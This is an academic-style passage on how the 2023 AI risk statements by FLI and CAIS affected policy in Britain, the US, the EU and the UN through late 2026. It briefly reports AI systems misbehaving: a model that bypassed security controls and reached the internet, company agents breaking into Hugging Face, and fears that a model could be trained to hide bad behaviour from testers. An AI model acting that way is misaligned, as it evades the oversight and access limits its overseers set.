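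CAIS was also one of the Taskforce's first partners. Hendrycks and his team were to help the Taskforce communicate with the wider scientific community before the summit. ARC Evals, a group that tests whether AI models could copy themselves and acquire resources, had the more technical job of helping to assess risks from future models. The government seems to have valued CAIS more for organizing scientists, which had made it famous, than for its findings. The Taskforce did not list FLI as a partner, although Tegmark was later invited to the summit.

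Sunak quoted the Extinction statement in full in a speech on 26 October, a week before the summit (Sunak 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). He also told listeners not to lose sleep over the risk and acknowledged that some experts thought it would never happen. He said Britain would not "rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Instead, he announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models and proposed an international panel of experts, inspired by the UN's climate panel, to report on the science.

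Sunak's response is good evidence for Haas's model, because he publicly admitted his uncertainty and set up bodies to reduce it. But Haas also noticed that some leaders use uncertainty as a reason to wait. Sunak had preferred light regulation before he heard the warnings, and he could now defend it by saying that the government needed to learn more first.

At the summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, Sunak wanted other governments to share his view of the danger. Two weeks earlier, Fortune (2023) had reported that a British draft described AI as capable of "catastrophic harm" and singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology. The countries attending, which included the United States and China, accepted most of this. According to a UK government press release, they agreed that AI had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and that risks could come from deliberate misuse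 or unintended problems of control. The word "extinction" no longer appeared, and the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) opens with the "enormous global opportunities" of AI.

Kinnard (2023) reported in *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* that binding rules were not a goal of the summit. Ministers told the UK Parliament that the summit's aims included working out what individual organizations should do about safety and where researchers could collaborate. During her visit, US Vice President Kamala Harris argued for attention to the "full spectrum" of risks, including harms that people were already suffering.

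Some scholars thought the summit's idea of safety was too narrow. A post on the academic blog Crooked Timber argued that it looked hundreds of years ahead and ignored cases in which AI errors had already denied people welfare payments or asylum. The complaint about ignoring present harms has some force, although Sunak said his institute would also examine bias and misinformation. But the complaint about looking too far ahead is unfair to the Taskforce, which wanted to test existing models for dangerous abilities in biology and hacking.

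In Britain, CAIS reached the second and third steps of the influence scale (wording and access). The Taskforce's shift to safety and the founding of the institute were decisions (step four), but no public document links either to CAIS or FLI, and neither was the moratorium FLI had asked for. Sunak looks more like a leader in need of advisers than one under pressure from campaigners, since he volunteered to host a summit.

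### The United States

Congress also took an interest in AI before CAIS published its statement. Verdict reports that in mid-May Altman testified voluntarily before a Senate judiciary subcommittee, where he warned of "significant harm to the world" and asked for regulation. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, said that Congress had failed to act in time on social media and should not repeat the mistake with AI. This regret would have given senators a reason to listen to Altman even without any mention of extinction.

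On 25 July the same subcommittee heard from Bengio, Russell and Amodei. All three had signed the Extinction statement, and Bengio and Russell had also signed the Pause letter. Scientists who had signed these warnings were now explaining the dangers to legislators in detail, as Haas would expect. In September Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed licenses for developers of the most advanced models. Their proposal had much in common with the regulation FLI wanted after a pause, but Congress did not pass it.

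President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October. It required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government when they were training one and to share the results of their safety tests. Companies also had to report any very large computing clusters they acquired, much as FLI had recommended in the Pause letter. The order does not mention human extinction, but its definition of the most dangerous models includes systems that could use deception to escape human control, which is close to the causal account that Hendrycks and other safety researchers give.

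Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classified 42 percent of the passages they coded in the presidential order as "risk", though they note that the order treats AI as more serious than ordinary risks and ties it to national security. The order also requires what FLI had recommended, but many other people were making similar recommendations by the autumn, so the similarity does not show that FLI's letter led to the requirement.

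*The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*, an article in The Daily Beast, instead credits the RAND Corporation with heavily shaping the order. The article relies partly on Politico's reporting about RAND's ties to effective altruism. If RAND did supply much of the text, the order would be an example of policy drafted by experts from an institution that had advised the American government for decades. FLI and CAIS would deserve credit only if their campaigns had made the White House more willing to accept RAND's proposals.

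In the United States, FLI and CAIS clearly got attention, and Tegmark and the best-known signatories got access. The executive order suited both organizations, but their influence on it is unproven. The hearings support Haas's model more than the other two. They also give Keck and Sikkink's model some support, because when a chief executive tells senators that his industry needs regulation, campaigners can later use that commitment against him. OpenAI's later opposition to safety bills gave them many chances to do so.

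### The European Union

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. The original proposal dealt with particular uses of AI, such as hiring and policing. National governments added general-purpose systems to their version in December 2022, and the European Parliament added duties for developers of foundation models to its version on 14 June 2023. When von der Leyen quoted the Extinction statement in her annual address to the Parliament on 13 September, the governments and the Parliament had already decided that the law should cover systems like GPT-4.

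Bareis and colleagues treat von der Leyen's speech as a sign that warnings of extinction were entering policy. It shows that CAIS had reached the second step. In it, she called the AI Act a model for the world and proposed an international panel on AI like the one on climate. She did not ask legislators for emergency powers or any new restriction to prevent extinction. The proposed panel fits Haas's model a little, because she wanted scientists to advise governments, but the AI Act was already well advanced.

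FLI has a better claim to have affected the Act itself, through lobbying that began long before the Pause letter. In August 2021 it urged the EU to cover general-purpose systems, which the Commission's proposal had largely overlooked. A draft by EU governments mentioned such systems that November. The timing is consistent with FLI's influence but does not prove it, because others had also noticed the gap.

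Late in the negotiations, in November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding duties for foundation models with codes of conduct. FLI and others wanted binding rules, and the deal that negotiators reached in December kept them. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it. The developer must also test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents if it poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than a set amount of computation.

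This dispute comes closest to the campaigns Keck and Sikkink studied. It involved reluctant governments to persuade, a specific provision to defend and organizations that had worked on the subject for years. It is still unclear how much FLI mattered, because the Parliament also wanted binding rules and had its own reasons to hold out.

The Bletchley summit's influence on the Act is easier to see. In the final text, adopted in 2024, a passage explaining systemic risk refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", the same words governments had used in the Bletchley Declaration. "Alignment" is the safety researchers' term for making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. The phrase is evidence that part of the experts' causal account passed from a diplomatic text into European law, though it does not show who first gave it to the diplomats.

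In the European Union, CAIS reached the second step through von der Leyen's speech, and FLI may have reached the fourth by lobbying for the general-purpose rules. Much of that lobbying happened before most people had heard of either statement.

### The United Nations

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, repeated the warning within two weeks. On 12 June he told reporters that the alarm over AI was loudest among the people who had developed it, and that experts had declared it an existential threat on a par with nuclear war. He was open to creating a UN agency for AI modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

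On 18 July the UN Security Council held its first meeting on AI. Britain held the presidency that month, and its foreign secretary, James Cleverly, chaired the meeting. The outside speakers were Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Yi Zeng, a Chinese AI researcher who had signed the Extinction statement. Guterres urged the Council to act and asked states to agree by 2026 to ban fully autonomous weapons. The Council adopted no resolution.

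Guterres announced an advisory body on AI on 26 October, the day of Sunak's speech. Its 39 members included Yi Zeng and FLI's co-founder Tallinn. FLI can therefore claim some access (step three), but the UN may have chosen Tallinn because he had also helped found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. CAIS had again supplied wording (step two).

Of the four cases, the appeal to the Security Council came closest to a classic securitizing move on behalf of humanity. The Council can authorize sanctions and war, so its recognition of a threat has consequences that applause in a parliament does not. But nobody asked it for extraordinary measures against AI companies, and it took none. Guterres's advisory body fits Haas's model of epistemic communities better, because officials who want to understand a problem typically set up such bodies.

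Guterres, von der Leyen and Sunak all credited the warning to experts or developers, and none of them named CAIS in these remarks. This is what one would expect if the warning's authority came from its signatories, since leaders could then quote CAIS's sentence without knowing anything about CAIS.

### What else could have caught their attention?

Several things happened in the spring of 2023 that would have drawn governments' attention to AI even if CAIS had not existed.

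| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-March | Britain announces its Taskforce |
| 29 March | FLI's Pause letter becomes public; Britain publishes its plans for regulating AI |
| 1 May | Hinton's resignation from Google becomes public |
| Mid-May | Altman asks the Senate for regulation |
| 19–21 May | Leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies call for "guardrails" on AI |
| 24 May | Sunak and three company heads discuss existential threats |
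| 30 May | CAIS publishes the Extinction statement |

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 best explains the timing. Ministers could try it themselves, and the British government used it to explain what a foundation model was in its April 2023 press release. ChatGPT also explains why a government would put £100 million into AI, but not why leaders would talk about extinction. A chatbot that writes essays might just as easily have made them think about schools or jobs, so they needed someone to connect it to the danger.

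Hinton made that connection for a large audience in the interviews he gave after leaving Google, and he would probably have given them without CAIS. His signature made the Extinction statement more newsworthy, and its hundreds of other signatories showed that they took his fears seriously. Officials may have heard about the interviews and the statement within the same month, so it is hard to tell how much each influenced them.

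The companies had better access than either nonprofit. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei met Sunak before CAIS had published anything, and Altman had spoken to the Senate a week earlier. Fortune (2023) notes that Altman had criticized the Pause letter for lacking technical detail about where a pause was needed, and then signed CAIS's much shorter text. Sunak told his audience in October that leaders should take the risks seriously when "so many of the biggest developers" warned of them. The company heads' signatures thus gave him a reason to act, as campaigners had hoped, but the companies could also tell him directly which actions they preferred.

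Critics also pointed to personal ties. Matt Clifford, who advised Sunak on the Taskforce from April and then helped prepare the summit, had co-founded the start-up investor Entrepreneur First. *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), by the campaign group The Citizens, reports that Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind, invested in Clifford's company in 2017 and again in a £130 million funding round in 2022. The group presents these investments as evidence of cronyism. They show that Clifford had business ties to people with an interest in AI policy, but not that those people asked him for anything. Hogarth also came from technology investment, but the government had him sell his stakes in companies that build foundation models.

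Sunak had economic motives too. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) links the summit plan to both the Extinction statement and ChatGPT, but also reports that some observers saw an economic calculation behind it. Sunak said openly that leadership in safe AI would attract jobs and investment to Britain. National prestige may have mattered as well. Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) reports that the Americans were reluctant to let Britain lead, and that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo used the summit to announce an American safety institute.

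These motives explain why a politician would want to host a summit about AI, but not why the summit was about safety. Sunak could have invited the same companies to a trade fair instead. Somebody had to persuade him that safety was important enough for a summit and respectable enough to attract other leaders. The 2023 warnings, Hinton's interviews and the companies' own testimony probably helped persuade him of both.

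The rules already in preparation matter most at the fourth step, decisions. The proposal for the AI Act was two years old when FLI published its letter, and Britain had chosen its regulatory approach by the day the letter came out. The White House had published AI principles in 2022. Officials already working on these rules may have used the warnings to justify what they wanted to do anyway, as Haas says leaders sometimes do with expert advice.

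Without the Extinction statement, Sunak and the company heads would still have discussed existential threats on 24 May, and the European Parliament might well have adopted the same position on foundation models in June. But Sunak and von der Leyen would not have had a one-sentence warning to quote that was signed by both the most cited scientists and the heads of the leading companies. CAIS's most likely contribution was making an existing concern easy for politicians to repeat. The Pause letter's influence is harder to assess because it came out before Hinton resigned and before every meeting and hearing in May, so it may have contributed to all of these events or to none.

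Frazier claims more broadly that officials in the United States, Britain, the European Union and, to a lesser extent, Japan expressed concerns that originated in the AI safety community. This is easier to defend than a claim about FLI or CAIS alone, because Christiano, Bengio and the researchers Hogarth hired all belonged to that community or worked closely with it. Governments might have consulted them even if neither nonprofit had collected signatures.

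### Did governments take any extraordinary measures?

The answer determines whether securitization succeeded under the strictest reading of the Copenhagen School's 1998 book. Floyd's test is easier to pass because a leader only has to change course and cite a threat as the reason.

The British Taskforce was meant to act quickly, but Hogarth explained that it followed the same rules as the rest of government. Ministers modeled it on the group that had quickly bought COVID-19 vaccines, and promised it the same "delegated authority" to make quick decisions. Hogarth brought in an official who had led the government's COVID strategy team, and praised his "General Groves" energy, a reference to Leslie Groves, the army officer who ran the Manhattan Project. The Taskforce was part of an ordinary department, the Treasury controlled its spending in the usual way, and ministers answered to Parliament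 for it.

The government also published a risk assessment that included work by the intelligence agencies, a step Sunak called "highly unusual". Publishing it made the government more open, the opposite of what Wæver feared.

British officials discovered the limits of their power when they tried to use the access that the companies had promised. In June Sunak announced that the three companies would give "early or priority access" to their models, but nobody had agreed on what this meant. Officials asked for the models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves and the most valuable thing such a company owns. The companies refused. According to TIME, the government dropped the request once it was clear that testers could do most of what they wanted through a chat window, and officials privately admitted that asking had been a mistake.

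The two sides then had to compromise over privacy. Because the tests would run on company computers, some researchers feared that a company could watch the tests and train its model to hide bad behavior. The companies agreed not to keep logs of the tests, and the testers agreed not to enter classified information. Britain negotiated for access and worried about annoying the companies, although a government that believed it faced an emergency could have asked Parliament for the power to inspect the models.

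Biden's order is the strongest candidate for an extraordinary measure. It required companies to report on their models under the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to direct industry during the Korean War. Using such a law without a new vote in Congress comes closer to emergency rule than Sunak's use of his budget did. But the companies only had to provide information and could keep training and selling their models. American administrations have also used the act for many routine purposes, including surveys of industry.

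Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells count these reporting duties as normal politics. They think securitization would probably be necessary for a stronger system, in which a government or international agency registered, monitored and controlled every AI model above a certain level of ability. No government introduced such a system in 2023. Their distinction is reasonable, although the legal route Biden chose was less ordinary than the duties.

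The EU passed its rules as ordinary legislation after more than two years of negotiation. The UN offered meetings and advice. No government imposed the moratorium that FLI called for, which would clearly have been an extraordinary measure.

On the strict reading, securitization therefore failed in all four cases. Floyd's test gives a more mixed result. Sunak passes most clearly, because his government shifted the Taskforce toward safety, founded the institute and gave the dangers of AI as the reason. But he named terrorism, crime and cyberattacks before loss of control, so he may have been responding mainly to those. Biden passes if the threat is to national security, since his order cites such dangers directly, but not if it is to humanity's survival. Von der Leyen named the threat of extinction but did not change course, since she continued with a law the EU was already making. Floyd's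 test doesn't fit Guterres well, because he set up an advisory body but asked states to take the main security measures, and they did not.

### Evidence that would settle the disputed links

The most valuable British documents would be the notes that officials prepared for Sunak before 24 May. If they mention the Extinction statement, TIME's sources are right and Downing Street knew about it early. CAIS could also help, since it confirmed each signature and should know when the three company heads signed. If the company heads agreed to sign only after 24 May, TIME's account of Sunak's question must be wrong.

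Officials must also have written advice on the Taskforce's new purpose between 24 April and 18 June. If a draft from before 30 May already put safety research first, the published Extinction statement could not have been the cause, though FLI's letter could still have contributed. If safety appeared only in June, the case that CAIS had influence would be stronger. Clifford and Nitarshan Rajkumar, the department's only AI researcher that spring, would be good people to interview. Hogarth credits Rajkumar and Michelle Donelan, the minister who recruited him, with a part in the government's investment in AI safety. Researchers could ask all three whom they consulted and which ideas they had before the warnings appeared.

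Drafts of the American order's reporting rules would show who proposed the computing thresholds and the reference to escaping human control. Emails between RAND and the White House would test the claim that RAND heavily shaped the text. The public can begin requesting Biden's presidential records in January 2030, five years after he left office, although some may stay closed for longer. Interviews with the drafters could provide answers sooner, but drafters may remember the experts they agreed with better than the ones they ignored, so researchers would also need to talk to people whose proposals the White House rejected.

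The drafts of von der Leyen's speech would show who suggested quoting CAIS and whether anyone connected the quotation to a particular rule. Comparing the negotiating papers on the AI Act with FLI's position papers and recorded meetings with officials could show whether legislators copied FLI's proposals. Interviews with the French, German and Italian negotiators would be especially useful, because they had opposed binding rules and could explain why they accepted a compromise. At the UN, the nomination papers for the advisory body would show whether Guterres's staff chose Tallinn for his role at FLI or for his other work.

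## What lasted from 2023 to late 2026

Much of the evidence from 2023 fits more than one of the three models. Later events are a better test, because the models differ on how influence ends. Haas expects influence to survive in institutions that experts helped to build. Keck and Sikkink expect it to last as long as campaigners keep pressing, if necessary in new places. Under the security model, it ends when governments start to see a different danger.

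The losses came first, between late September 2024 and mid-February 2025. California's governor vetoed a safety bill that CAIS's lobbying arm had sponsored, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and Britain removed "Safety" from the name of its AI institute.

### Institutions

The summits that began at Bletchley Park continued, but safety stopped being their main subject. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies still promised to publish the level of risk at which they would consider a model too dangerous. France called the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, the AI Action Summit. US Vice President JD Vance told delegates there that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. About 60 countries signed the closing statement. The United States and Britain refused, and Britain complained that the text did not deal properly with national security. India called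 the 2026 summit the AI Impact Summit.

Three days after the Paris summit, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He told it to focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and said it would not work on bias or free speech. Kyle belonged to the Labour government that had replaced Sunak's in July 2024. The institute had survived that change of government, as Haas's model predicts, and the security model predicts the new orders it received.

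The institute's work changed less than its new name suggests. The original Taskforce had also planned to test models for dangerous abilities in biology and hacking. In July 2025 the renamed institute launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment and keeping AI systems under human control. It mainly gave up the work on bias that Sunak had promised, and people worried about extinction had never considered that work the priority.

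The American institute changed more. Paul Christiano, one of the best-known researchers on loss of control, had become its head of AI safety in April 2024, the kind of appointment that Haas thought would make influence last. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and presented the change as a turn away from regulation. The center kept its voluntary testing agreements with companies, but its new tasks included assessing foreign rivals' AI systems.

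The International AI Safety Report kept its name and subject while the summits moved on to other matters. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly also set up a permanent scientific panel on AI with 40 members. Guterres's advisory body, which included Tallinn, had recommended such a panel the year before. Companies are not obliged to follow either the report or the panel.

### Laws

Biden had made his reporting rules by executive order, so Trump could remove them without a vote in Congress. He revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and developers no longer had to tell the federal government about their largest training runs. Haas's followers had feared that an opposing party would make dislike of safety rules part of its program, and the 2024 Republican platform had done so. It called the order a hindrance to innovation and promised to repeal it.

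California State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 to cover AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down completely, and it would have let the state sue them over disasters. Hinton and Bengio supported it, and the legislature passed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, regardless of how people used them, and might give the public a false sense of security.

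Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, one of the group's leaders, had publicly opposed SB 1047. Wiener drew on the group's report for a milder bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. Under SB 53, large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state. The law also protects employees who raise concerns, and its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that escapes its developer's control. It leaves out SB 1047's requirements for audits and a shutdown capability.

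This is the clearest link between CAIS and a law. Its lobbying arm sponsored the first bill, and the senator behind it later got a weaker version passed. But Newsom signed that version only after experts from outside the AI safety network had worked out what they considered reasonable, so several groups deserve credit for the law.

Other states followed. In December 2025, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act, a similar law written by Assemblyman Alex Bores and a colleague in the state senate. It takes effect in January 2027. Around May 2026, the Illinois legislature passed a bill that Akhil, in FLI's newsletter, called America's strongest AI safety bill.

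One such bill failed in Utah after the White House opposed it. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5 percent of the vote, so Republican voters in his district evidently did not punish him for the bill.

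Biden's order applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and this threshold outlasted the order, which was revoked. California used it in SB 53, Fiefia used it in his bill, and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill on the most advanced AI, use it too. FLI was among those who had suggested such a measure. The threshold's survival in state law is the sort of influence that Dunlop thought could continue after the experts had left.

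More of the AI risk organizations' influence lasted in the European Union than elsewhere. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and officials asked independent experts to draft a code of practice on how companies could comply. Bengio chaired the working group on technical ways to reduce risk, and one of his vice-chairs was Nitarshan Rajkumar, formerly of the British technology department. The code lists loss of control as one of four dangers that developers of the most capable models must assess. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

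Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has also had the power to enforce these rules. It can demand information, test a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue. Akhil listed the start of enforcement among that month's main news, but after only a few months it is too early to tell how firmly the Commission will use its powers. The code is still the best example since 2023 of what Haas described, because experts from the network wrote their account of the danger into a routine that officials must now follow regardless of press coverage.

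American state laws are less secure. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new audit, risk transparency and incident reporting duties on AI developers, which are the main subjects of SB 53. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, has since proposed letting states keep stricter rules. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that her Republican co-sponsor has not agreed to the changes.

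### Who governments listened to, and about what

In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan with "Winning the Race" in its title, meaning the race with China. The plan included research on understanding and controlling AI systems, but as one item in a program to build AI faster. Sears's theory of great power rivalry would predict this change of definition, and safety advocates lost influence as it happened.

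Trump kept to this view when alarm returned in 2026. In September he dismissed calls for guardrails as part of a "hoax" and argued that public anger toward AI could make the United States "lose a war" with China over AI dominance, according to The National's *'Pro-human' or 'sick conspiracy'?* (2026). Akhil had reported in the spring that Trump had endorsed an AI kill switch, so his record is not perfectly consistent. But Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress in September and cited his opposition as one reason.

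Congress found it easier to agree on China than on loss of control. Lau and colleagues report that in November the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding limits on chip sales to the annual defense bill. No bill on loss of control had comparable support.

Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit on AI and civil rights, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that policymakers now either lean into AI safety or push back against it. Some Republicans were still among those leaning in. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) home page shows Tegmark at a round table on AI policy hosted by Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, and, in another picture, with Pope Leo XIV. These pictures prove only that FLI had access to people outside the White House.

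### FLI turns to voters, churches and unions

FLI published its next famous statement in October 2025. According to the Center for AI Safety, the statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing so. Early signatories included five Nobel laureates and several religious leaders. FLI had asked for a six-month pause in 2023, but the ban it now proposed had no end date and could be lifted only with public support.

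Its next project relied much less on scientists. FLI gathered about 90 political, religious and community leaders at a hotel in New Orleans in late January 2026. They did not know who else was coming until they arrived, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears*, which relays reporting by The Verge. Technology executives had attended FLI's Asilomar conference in 2017, but this time FLI left the industry out because it thought companies had dominated earlier discussions.

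The result was the Pro-Human AI Declaration, released in March. It contains 34 principles under five themes, including human control, the concentration of power and company liability. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* lists demands such as labels on AI-generated content, no legal personhood for AI, and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm. Supporters ranged from the American Federation of Teachers to Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser.

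*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) still includes loss of control, but alongside other concerns. Its preamble opens with a "race to replace" people as caregivers, companions and workers, and adds dangers to childhood, family and faith. Polling that FLI released with the declaration explains this choice. It found that 83 percent of Americans agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI, and 77 percent that companies must not exploit children through emotional attachment to AI (Future of Life Institute, 2026). People rarely disagree with such statements, so the figures are weak evidence of what they would give up for these principles. But the principles gave unions and churches a reason to join that a warning of extinction had not.

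FLI also spent money on this audience, budgeting up to $8 million for advertisements in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that FLI had funded 30 media projects by April 2026 and planned, according to its application form, to spend $100,000 a month on them. FLI opened an online hub on AI lawsuits and filed a brief in the New York Times's case against OpenAI. Aguirre, by then FLI's chief executive, also co-founded the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has over 50 member organizations and plans to work with countries other than the United States and China.

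On 15 September FLI held a Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. The program included Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, as well as Bannon and the president of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation. Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders asked for a pause on advanced AI until a new federal regulator was operating, and for a treaty with China. His demand is close to the Pause letter's. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, talked mostly about unemployment and the dignity of work.

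Keck and Sikkink's model closely fits this history. With the White House against it, FLI turned to states, courts, churches and voters, and recruited established organizations of a kind that had been missing in 2023. It also started grading companies on safety in a regular index, which makes it easier to hold them to their promises. Other campaigners tried to hold companies to the promises made in Seoul. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter organized by PauseAI that accused Google DeepMind of breaking its commitments by releasing a new model before publishing full safety information.

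Leicht's fear that a broad coalition would drop the risk of extinction has only partly come true. Representative Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, told the Assembly that the country must ban systems too powerful for humans to control. But Roy's speech shows that a coalition can agree to restrain AI companies and still disagree about which danger justifies it. Legislators may then write the law to address the danger that most voters mention.

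CAIS changed less. It continued to publish research, including the Remote Labor Index, a test of whether AI can do freelance projects that people had been paid for. In late 2025 CAIS reported that the best system could complete only 2.5 percent of them. A repeatable test that can prove either enthusiasts or skeptics wrong is closer to Haas's idea of expertise than an open letter is.

### The money in the 2026 elections

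The industry took safety laws seriously enough to campaign against the legislators who wrote them. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees that wanted light federal rules, started in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investor Marc Andreessen, among others. A rival network, Public First, began a few months later with the support of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other advocates of safety rules.

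The two networks fought hardest over Bores, who had written New York's law, when he ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found in election records that they spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores alone. He lost, but the victory cost Leading the Future a second donation of $25 million, which Brockman withdrew after protests by OpenAI employees (*AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, NDTV Profit, 2026). The network stayed away from most of the close races in November.

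| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter rules on AI | Light federal rules |
| Spending in the 2026 elections | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided when counted |
| Best-known result | Wiener elected to the House | Bores defeated in his primary |

The win rates are not comparable, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, some of whom had no record on AI. Its winners also did not all share its views. Byron Donalds, whom it backed with over $2 million in Florida's race for governor, came out in favor of the state regulations its donors opposed.

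The Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Two thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) ties the backlash mainly to data centers, which 43 cities voted to restrict on the same day. Advocates may therefore have had little to do with it, since voters can oppose a nearby data center without having heard of FLI. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) similarly describes Democrats in Texas and Ohio who won by campaigning on local unease about data centers.

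Extinction did come up in the victory speech of Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, who won easily. He complained about rich men who build bunkers while warning that their own AI might end humanity. Whether he meant to endorse the warning or to mock the people who give it, he assumed that a general audience would recognize it, an assumption a politician would have been unlikely to make before 2023.

Public First's spending also doesn't show that FLI or CAIS had gained political influence. Much of the money came from people connected with Anthropic, a company that the Pause letter had asked to stop work. An advocacy network can accept help from such an ally, but it cannot count on their interests staying aligned for long.

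### Kalish's verdict of no lasting influence

Kalish (2025) used Haas's model to ask almost the same question in *Existential Risk*, a thesis finished in April of that year. The thesis compares the United States and China between 2015 and 2024 and asks why the AI safety community failed to gain lasting influence in either. Kalish found that the community had many of the attributes of an epistemic community, but that great-power rivalry kept its advice from mattering. In the United States, Biden's officials were receptive at first, but deregulation and strategic competition later took priority. In China, experts took part in official institutions, but the state put ideological conformity and national security first.

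Rivalry is an explanation from outside Haas's model. If it can sideline even a strong group of experts, how governments define the danger matters more than the experts' quality, as the security model holds. A simpler explanation is that the community lacked the shared tests of validity that Haas's model requires.

Kalish was writing three months after Trump's return, too early to judge what would last. Nothing since has overturned Kalish's verdict on the federal government. Trump's administration has opposed safety laws, and by the beginning of December 2026 Congress had passed none of its main bills on the most advanced AI. But the verdict is now too strong for the United States as a whole, because California and New York have laws that name catastrophic risks, and people close to the safety community helped write those laws. Kalish also leaves out Britain and the European Union, where Haas's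 model fits best. Without those cases, a reader could conclude that experts always lose to power politics.

The effect in China is harder to judge. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, traces the origins of the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to the British and American institutes. It writes that the Extinction statement and the Bletchley summit, in which prominent Chinese scientists took part, "legitimized AI safety as a potential policy priority", though one less important than economic growth. Well-connected Chinese experts then built the association. This effect has lasted longer than any the statement had in Washington, but the association exists mainly to give China a voice in international discussions, and there is little sign that it restrains Chinese companies.

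Western warnings still reach Chinese readers. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* examined more than 60 mainland media reports on four Western essays and found that the reports usually summarized the dangers credibly and with urgency, but often left out competition with the United States and control by the Communist Party. This is probably consistent with Kalish's view, since the omitted parts concern state power.

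### A legacy, or a new alarm?

By autumn 2026 the leading companies were doing some of what FLI had asked for in 2023. In September OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one of them bypassed security controls and reached the internet. On 30 November Anthropic said it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help improve later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) says the 14-day period could grow. The same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI should be allowed to exceed human intelligence, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*.

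These delays were still much smaller steps than FLI had demanded in the Pause letter, but no company had made any in 2023.

But recent events explain them well enough. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had asked for a way to slow down, as Akhil reported that month. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he had changed his mind "over the last few months", and the first reason he gave was how much faster AI had been advancing since about the summer. He had signed the Extinction statement three years earlier but had not slowed anything down. A frightened company might have acted the same way if the statement had never existed.

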